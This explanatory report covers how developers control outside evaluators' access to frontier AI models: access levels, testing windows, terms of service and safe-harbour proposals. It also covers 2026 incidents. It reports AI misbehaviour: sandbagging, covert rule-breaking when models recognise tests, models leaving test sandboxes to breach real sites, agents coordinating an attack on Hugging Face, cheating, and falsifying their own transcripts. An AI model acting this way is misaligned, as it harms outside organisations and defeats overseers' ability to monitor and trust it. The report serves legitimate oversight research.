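# Controlling Outside Access to Frontier AI Systems and to Information About Them

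## Who can examine frontier AI systems, and what can be withheld from them

A small number of companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models. Outsiders want to know what such a model can do and how it might fail, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon or whether it still follows instructions when nobody is checking. The company usually keeps the model and the records of its development on its own servers, so it largely decides who can examine them. Governments increasingly influence that decision by requiring or restricting access.

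The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or examines the developer's safety practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much work AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research specialises in detecting when AI systems deceive. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which the institute gave Anthropic's Claude models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. Academic researchers mostly work with models that any customer can use or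 download. Reporters depend on company statements, documents and staff who will talk. The public gets the system card, which is the developer's own published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

### What each kind of access lets an evaluator conclude

A developer might ask an evaluator to check a new model for what researchers call sandbagging, which is deliberately scoring low on tests to hide its abilities. Companies choose safeguards partly based on test scores, so a model that sandbags could reach users with weaker safeguards than it needs.

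In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that what an auditor can find out depends on the auditor's access. They took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing, and added "outside-the-box" themselves. Black-box access means only being able to send a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect or alter the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and activations (the intermediate values it computes as it works), and to study how it behaves after fine-tuning (further training). Grey-box access covers the range in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. Outside-the-box information is material about the model, such as code, training data, documents, the results of the developer's own tests, and what staff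 can tell auditors. Much of their case rests on the logical point that queries can show a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries can guarantee that there is none.

The black-box evaluator in the example gives the model an exam and sees a low score. If rewording the questions produces a much higher score, the model already had the ability, but the evaluator learns very little from failing to find such a rewording.

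*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) turned this problem into a contest between two teams. One team trained five models, including two "sandbaggers" that underperformed on purpose, and the other tried to identify them. In the first round, the detecting team could read transcripts, vary the prompts and inspect activations, but could not retrain the models. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. Black-box methods failed because the sandbaggers had been trained to imitate a weaker model, so their outputs resembled those of a model that was actually weak. Activations were more informative. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads activations for signs of deception, correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks, but it also raised false alarms over harmless quirks such as frequent double negatives.

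In the second round, the team could retrain the models. Training on a single correct worked answer brought every sandbagger up to full performance. But some harmless models also improved, and the team still classified only two of five correctly. An evaluator with fine-tuning access could therefore report roughly what a model can do at its best, which is probably the most important information for a release decision, but might not be able to tell whether the model had been hiding it. The sandbaggers were artificial (they underperformed unless a password appeared), and Taylor and colleagues caution that it may be easier to bring out the abilities of such models than of ones that came to sandbag in some other way.

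Outside-the-box information can also help evaluators judge whether anything in training would have taught the model to hide its capabilities. In November 2025, METR sent OpenAI a checklist about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR also examined 81 transcripts that included the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer, and found no indication of sandbagging. It concluded that significant tampering was unlikely, but said that it had not verified OpenAI's statements, that its evidence was weak, and that it might not have found direct evidence even if the model had been sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) attributes METR's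 greater confidence about the earlier GPT-5 to the same combination of reasoning text and company answers.

### The argument in 2026, and a scale of access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, adds that models increasingly recognise tests, a complication that has grown since Casper and colleagues wrote. Sometimes this recognition appears in a model's chain of thought, where an evaluator who can read that text will catch it. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to see whether the recognition affected its behaviour. The rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. This is decent causal evidence, for one model, that test results understate misbehaviour when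 the model recognises the test.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its output. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview, it found unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model stated it. Apollo concludes that evaluators should have access to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also asks that outsiders get whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo has an interest here, since it evaluates models for the large developers and would itself receive the access. The figures on unstated awareness come from a developer's internal work, so they show what the tools can find, but not how well an outside team would use them in the time it gets.

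"Deeper access" is a vague phrase to negotiate over. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, partly to clarify the European Union's undefined standard of "appropriate" access. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
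|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; checkpoints (versions saved during training); a version without refusal training; raw chain of thought; filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training data; system prompt (standing instructions); the company's assertions about its own tests; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control of sampling; word probabilities; responses of the safety filters | Tool configurations and settings; detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
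| AL3 | Activations and gradients (the signals that guide training); fine-tuning towards any objective; full access to the filters | Breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on employee access | More than 20 business days |

The boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access are somewhat arbitrary. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box and count raw chain of thought as black-box. Charnock and colleagues think companies could easily provide AL2, and they knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. For the sandbagging question, the step from AL1 to AL2 seems to be the important one because it adds fine-tuning.

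### Five points of control

Depth is only one of the things a developer or a government can limit. Control can apply at five points:

1. Who enters. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports up to September 2026, twelve of them done in partnership with a developer. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose makers publish the weights, so METR needed nobody's permission. Governments can narrow the door as well: OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) records that OpenAI began with a small group of partners at the US government's request, and told the government who they were.
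2. How deep they see, into the model and into the records around it.
3. How long they have.
4. What they may publish, and who reads it first.
5. Which staff may speak to them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied a draft internal review. Answers that a company prepares are useful, but they differ from a private conversation with the engineer who ran the test.

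Giving evaluators more of one kind of access does not make up for restricting another. Charnock and colleagues observe that internal documents are of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them, and that some hidden flaws remain hard to find from outside even with full documentation.

### The usual terms before autumn 2026

Outside testing before release was mostly short until developers began to offer some evaluators employee-like access in autumn 2026. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that system cards and evaluators had disclosed. An AI model did much of the collecting and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the list is more useful for finding the original disclosures than as a source itself.

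| Model | Evaluator | Documented window |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
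| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

All of these are shorter than the 20 business days in AL1. Many companies disclosed no duration, and the undisclosed windows may have been longer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Google DeepMind said its longest window was between three and five weeks, and xAI said its longest was more than five weeks. Neither company named the evaluators.

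The length of an access period also overstates the time evaluators have to work. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. OpenAI declared the later version final on 11 November. The next day, METR learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken too long.

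The access was also modest in depth. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that the deepest access they gave was to a model without filters or, at three of the four, without refusal training. Both still count as black-box access on the scale above. The government institutes sometimes got more. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic had shown UK AISI and CAISI the architecture and known weaknesses of their safeguards.

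Companies normally reviewed outside evaluations before publication. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed no conclusions and softened no wording because of the review. When METR published on GPT-5 the year before, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been removed: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and some context about an interim report. The reported effects of review were minor, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers that the work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

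The same evaluation shows how much outside evaluators can depend on what a company volunteers. METR had the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, but still could not settle on a capability figure. Its estimate of how long a task the model could complete half the time ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the model's frequent cheating. METR based its view of the model's conduct partly on internal incidents that OpenAI chose to share, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that evaluators testing a model before release cannot check whether later models are simply getting better at evading the company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

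Payment complicates evaluators' independence less than one might expect, because even unpaid evaluators need the companies to invite them back. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although it accepts access and free usage from the companies.

### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the position of an industry body whose members build frontier models. It supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts", and says assessors should get only the minimum information they need, under confidentiality agreements and access controls that protect training data and weights. It also says that thorough replication takes substantial time and computing power, and that few people have both testing skills and knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons.

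Charnock and colleagues, who want wider access, describe the risks more concretely. Someone who obtained the weights would have the model. Word probabilities alone can reveal parts of a model's architecture. A version without refusals could assist a malicious evaluator in a cyberattack, and a leaked list of weak points in the safeguards would help anyone trying to get past them. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how between them. Company staff have to supervise the access, often close to a release date, and the model may change so much during a long test that the evaluator has studied a version the company never releases.

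Concerns about theft and trade secrets have fairly good answers. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that let auditors run white-box analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and secure on-site rooms for work that needs more access. They note that nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already handle sensitive material under professional and legal duties, and suggest that employees may be the greater danger because rival companies constantly recruit them. But they say that nobody has yet worked out how to build interfaces that are both flexible and secure enough, and that without legal backing a company might not be able to enforce its rules on auditors as firmly as on its own staff. Neither paper measures how often evaluators leak information, so these comparisons rest on analogy. The demand on staff time seems harder to address, because every safeguard against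 the other risks adds to it.

Some companies have argued that outsiders don't need access to a system's internals at all. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The sandbagging contest is also evidence against it, although the contest did not involve source code.

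### Secrecy, confidentiality, censorship and prior restraint

People use terms such as secrecy, confidentiality, censorship and prior restraint interchangeably in arguments about AI companies. Secrecy means that the holder of information keeps it back. For example, a company that never publishes its training data binds only its own people. Contractual confidentiality binds someone who agreed to it, as METR did in exchange for early access. It often includes pre-publication review, which is a right to read a text before publication and to ask for or require changes. Censorship means that an authority suppresses or alters what others would publish, whether or not they consented. Prior restraint is narrower and means a government or court order that forbids publication in advance.

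OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports is a confidentiality term in a contract. METR could have refused the terms and tested the public model after release, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who do so may publish without its approval. But an evaluator has less freedom to refuse than a party to most contracts, because only one company can supply the unreleased model. Readers also miss any conclusion OpenAI blocks, even if the evaluator agreed to the terms voluntarily.

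## Independent researchers, vetted users and the outside test incidents of 2026

An evaluator who turns down a developer's contract and tests the released product is still bound by the developer's terms of service, a contract that everyone accepts when opening an account. A researcher with no other agreement has only the rights that any customer has.

### Terms of service as a limit on testing

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November, ban both "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". A clause in the part about training other models allows "model evaluation and benchmarking". A university researcher can therefore measure how well ChatGPT answers medical questions, but disguising a request for self-harm advice to see whether ChatGPT will give it looks like a breach. OpenAI does not define where evaluation ends and unsolicited safety testing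 begins. Its list of the latest changes mentions neither ban, so both probably predate this version.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also forbid individual customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", get around rate limits or extract output automatically. Large-scale testing therefore has to go through the API, which lets software send requests to a model. API customers have separate terms, but OpenAI's *Business terms* bind them to the company's policies too.

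Anthropic's consumer terms likewise ban "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" and conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, the second ban could cover a careful published account of a dangerous flaw, although we can't tell from the wording alone how Anthropic enforces it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's usage policy of 12 November 2026 also requires permission to train other models on Claude's output. It applies even to people who reach Claude through a cloud provider.

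*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. It found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and precision, creating particular complications for security research, computational social science and psychology. A researcher may be allowed to run a test on one company's model but prohibited from running the same test on another's.

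The companies have a good reason for these bans, since someone trying to misuse a model and someone studying misuse may type the same thing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) accept that the terms exist to deter malicious users, but argue that the terms also deter honest researchers. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. In the one case they describe, Midjourney gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Lost subscription fees can soon reach hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on payment cards and email addresses make it hard to open another account.

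It is hard to say how much research the terms have prevented. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, and they describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Their account of the wider effects comes from informal discussions among people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. Participants in those discussions described subtler effects than outright bans. Researchers waited for someone else to go first, chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, and shared results only with close contacts.

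Rate limits and model changes restrict testing even when nobody breaks a rule. A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. This hardly matters for common faults, but if a fault appears in one reply out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a limit of 500 replies a day, for example, that takes two months.

The model may well change in the meantime. Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the proposal, said that companies change deployed models frequently. In its Terms of Use, OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before changing the terms in ways that significantly disadvantage customers, and advance notice if it discontinues a service. It does not promise there to give notice before altering a model that stays on sale. The tester could end up with a sample from two different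 models, and if the company replies that it has already fixed the fault, nobody outside can check the old version. Longpre and colleagues therefore list continued access to an unchanging model among the things researchers need.

### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Software companies already make such promises to people who look for security holes. In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all paid rewards for reports of security flaws, and some had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Longpre and colleagues proposed a two-part safe harbour that would extend the protection to good-faith testing for any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids.

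Under the legal part, a company promises not to sue or threaten to sue anyone who follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. It also gives up claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) for bypassing technical protections, and waives any of its terms that would forbid the work.

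The technical part covers researchers' accounts. The company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, to offer a transparent appeal when it restricts someone, and to reinstate them if it was wrong. It also offers an access programme with independent review of applications, and promises not to limit research because the results might go against its interests.

In return, researchers must test only the systems the rules cover, avoid harming users, stop if they come across private data, and report flaws promptly. They must keep details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would break the law.

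Critics could object that criminals will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone who exploited a flaw or hid it would not qualify. This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly whether to cut off an account whose requests look dangerous. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues also warn that companies might choose only a few partners and leave out their critics.

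Of the conditions for a legal safe harbour, companies seem least likely to accept giving up the final decision on who acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues call this the most important condition, and in 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves.

OpenAI adopted part of the proposal before it was published. After reading a draft, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors thought the scope was still ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, even though more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for it. The brief shares several authors with the original paper and draws on the same review of seven companies, so it is weak independent confirmation. *Frontier AI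 Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) still recommended safe harbours, provided that auditors follow established best practice and the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability for harm. OpenAI's partial change therefore remains the clearest adoption of the proposal, and the company's current usage policies do not explain how that protection fits with the ban on unsolicited safety testing.

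A company's promise could in any case remove only some of the risks to a researcher in the United States:

| Risk | Who can act | What a company safe harbour does |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the account | The developer | The technical part addresses it |
| A civil suit for breach of terms, or under the CFAA or DMCA | The developer | The legal part rules it out for research within the rules |
| Prosecution under the CFAA, or under the DMCA for wilful violations for profit | Prosecutors | Nothing |
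| Prosecution for generating illegal content, especially images | Prosecutors in some jurisdictions | Nothing |

Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as work on security flaws and vulnerabilities, so someone testing a model for racist or deceptive output can't be sure of being covered. Researchers also have reason to worry about civil claims. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Defending itself against a newspaper's lawsuit is different from suing an academic, but the argument shows how a company might describe adversarial testing.

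A researcher who thinks a suspension is wrong has limited remedies. Under OpenAI's US consumer terms, the researcher can first appeal to the support team. If that fails, most disputes go to informal negotiation and then private arbitration, unless the customer opted out within 30 days of opening the account. The terms cap OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months. OpenAI can go straight to court for an order to stop what it considers abuse of its services.

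### Vetted access to the strongest cyber models

In 2026 developers began reserving some capabilities for approved users. From April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos to about 50 partners under Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved users. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. In June a US order restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.

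OpenAI had already launched a vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes it as a system that checks cybersecurity researchers' identities and gives them more permissive models for defensive work. The paper notes that the programme covers no other kind of testing. An academic who works on software security may therefore qualify, but one who studies deception or self-harm has no equivalent programme to apply to.

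The developer decides who gets access. Under OpenAI's general procedure for exceptions to its usage policies, the company considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Any approval covers only that partner and that use, and may require written terms. The policies neither exclude nor protect critics. A customer can appeal against enforcement, but a refused applicant has no stated right to reasons or to an outside review, which Longpre and colleagues' access programme would have provided. They came away from discussions in 2024 with a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants, and that people without connections might never hear back. That evidence is informal and predates the cyber programmes, so it may not describe how companies choose partners now.

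Admission to one of these programmes is also different from permission to evaluate the model. A company that uses Mythos to find vulnerabilities in its own software learns a lot about the software and something about the model's skill. It has no particular reason to check whether the model conceals what it is doing, or to publish what it finds.

### Models that left their test environments

The best evidence for tight restrictions came from testers the developers had already approved. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents at outside testers, both separate from its own agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face that month.

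The first incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute, during a routine evaluation that began on 25 July and required models to break into a simulated network. The institute switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse, to measure the models' underlying ability, and gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the simulated networks the models could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not cover what the models were allowed to do on the open internet. The institute considers that omission a possible contributing cause of the incident.

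Models went beyond the scope of the test in 19 identified events. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved models from another developer. Sol used real outside accounts and services while looking for a way into the simulated network, although the task did not require using them. It also put attack code on a server that it had made reachable from the internet, but the setup did not work, and there was no evidence that any real system had contacted the server. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August.

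Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, notified OpenAI of the other incident on 29 July. The exercise was supposed to be offline, and the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The invented name of a practice target happened to match that of a real website, and a model broke into the real site and operated it using credentials it had found. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's data, though its audit was still under way. It paused the evaluations, added safeguards and reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same test environment.

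Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, as it reported on 31 August, and later resumed them. OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing within weeks, including how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees their scope, and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test, and establish clearer procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation, and it imposed no new requirements on testers in its announcement.

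These incidents are a strong argument for controlling access to models without safeguards. The institute has professional security monitoring and still took up to three days to notice a problem. A small academic group with the same access might have taken longer, or never noticed. It seems reasonable to ask anyone who wants such a model to show they can contain it.

The incidents are a much weaker argument against access for researchers with ordinary accounts. OpenAI stressed that the test conditions did not reflect how its public products behave, and both testers were working with its agreement. Keeping outsiders away would not have solved the problem, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has some interest in attributing the incidents to test conditions at other organisations, but it also acknowledged that the models' growing abilities had contributed.

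### RUSI's proposal for secure access

Hurel and colleagues published their paper in May 2026, two months before these disclosures. They were trying to reconcile developers' security worries with evaluators' need for access. Google supported the project, and 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and elsewhere contributed.

The proposal has two main parts. The first is a matrix that rates most combinations of access type and security risk as low, medium or high. The ability to alter a model's internal parameters is the most dangerous type of access in the matrix, because a malicious evaluator could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Ordinary querying is among the least dangerous overall, but it rates high for the risk of getting around safety controls. The proposal describes the ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The second part lists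 controls for each risk and states whether the developer is solely responsible for them or shares responsibility with the evaluator. The controls include login credentials that expire automatically, secure hardware for handling model weights, logs of test sessions and security checks on evaluators' staff.

This is a fairly good answer to developers who refuse deep access on security grounds. For instance, if a developer worries that an evaluator's login will stay active after the contract ends, the login can be set to expire automatically, with little effect on the evaluation. A developer who still refuses would have to explain which risk the controls don't address.

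Independent researchers get much less from the paper. Its controls are designed for access that a developer has deliberately granted under a contract or similar agreement, and the paper's safe harbour is one possible clause in that agreement. Someone with an ordinary account would first have to persuade a company to sign one. Security assessments and staff screening also cost money, so smaller groups might find it harder to qualify than they do now.

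The July incidents exposed a different weakness. Hurel and colleagues mention that models may misbehave on their own, but they concentrate on people who steal, leak or misuse what evaluators can access. One of their access types covers tools and network connections, which were central to the incidents at both the UK institute and Irregular. In their matrix, they mark accidental exposure and "weaponisation" (using the model to cause real-world harm) as not applicable to that type. The paper also covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, so it excludes government testers such as the UK institute.

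Some of the listed controls would still have been useful. One is an agreement on incident notification, which might have shortened the six days between the institute's discovery and its message to OpenAI if it had set a fixed deadline. The matrix is meant to be revised as evidence comes in, and the incidents suggest adding harm that a model does to outsiders during a test, with controls for isolating the test network and stopping a run. OpenAI put both isolation and stopping conditions on the agenda for its own review.

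## The Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI and the dismissals that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI let three outsiders study the records at its offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, was working for METR under contract. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes what the agents had done and the terms of the access OpenAI gave the investigators. As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to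 OpenAI's models for the analysis.

### What the investigators could ask

METR had published a proposal for this kind of inquiry the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. It considered the central questions to be what "motives" drove the agents and how those motives arose from training and deployment.

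The agreement of 29 July covered less than that. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added a seventh question, about whether the test had contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes.

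The investigators could therefore examine whether the test had encouraged the attack, but not whether training had. The test was worth examining, because its creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the required way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. One OpenAI researcher also mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took orders from each other. Wijk and colleagues could report this remark but had no mandate to investigate it.

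OpenAI also chose the period the investigators examined, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model had first gained administrator access to an internal software store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account support the end date. However, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI disclosed both facts at a security conference in early August, but the three investigators never checked its account of those events because they fell outside the chosen period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page report, published on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, covered the whole sequence. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's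 report beforehand.

### Two days that became six

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and asked for more. OpenAI gave them about 200 more and a full copy of the message board, but the copy arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

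On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, which would give them more assurance that they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap clearly. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that assembling the complete records would take substantially longer, but invited them back to learn how it had put together the data they already had.

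They then tested how much was missing by picking messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran a larger check and estimated that the transcripts captured about 30% of the activity. It invited the investigators back again and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

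| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of agent activity captured |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% |

The 30% figure comes from messages about the attack and the 90% figure from messages of all kinds, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

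The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained clear cases. All the cases they found were small tests, but the possibility of falsification matters to anyone who uses transcripts as evidence, and an inquiry that ended on 31 July would have missed it. The investigators also discovered that what they had thought was the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

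OpenAI deserves some credit for confirming the investigators' finding that its data were incomplete and then supplying most of what was missing. But the published terms did not require it to do either, and the investigators could not have obtained the transcripts if it had refused.

Even at the end of the inquiry, the investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems directly. They also had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. They warn that Sol made errors, often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and might have lied without their noticing.

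### What OpenAI removed and what the investigators changed

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and the two sides tried to agree on wording to mark the redactions.

The most visible restriction was on quoting the agents' chain of thought. The private version of the report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model, and details of how often the agents' computing environments had reset. The investigators warn in a chart caption that they may have rounded the reset counts "in some way that we are intentionally not describing".

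The investigators state on the first page that, except where the report explicitly notes it, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This covers only the unmarked redactions, so the marked ones may still have removed something important. For those, readers have to rely on the individual notes. The investigators say that the missing details about resets were not material, for example, but they give no such assurance about the missing context on the model's training. How training had produced the behaviour was also outside the agreed scope, so the public probably learned least about that.

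In October, Reuters cited a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies, who said that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The training of the internal model seems to be an example, since both a rival and anyone trying to work out why the agents behaved as they did could learn from it.

OpenAI commented on more than confidential material, and in response the investigators made "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They explain in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and doesn't want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. They were also aware that they might give AI developers a reason not to bring in external researchers after future serious incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment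 calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

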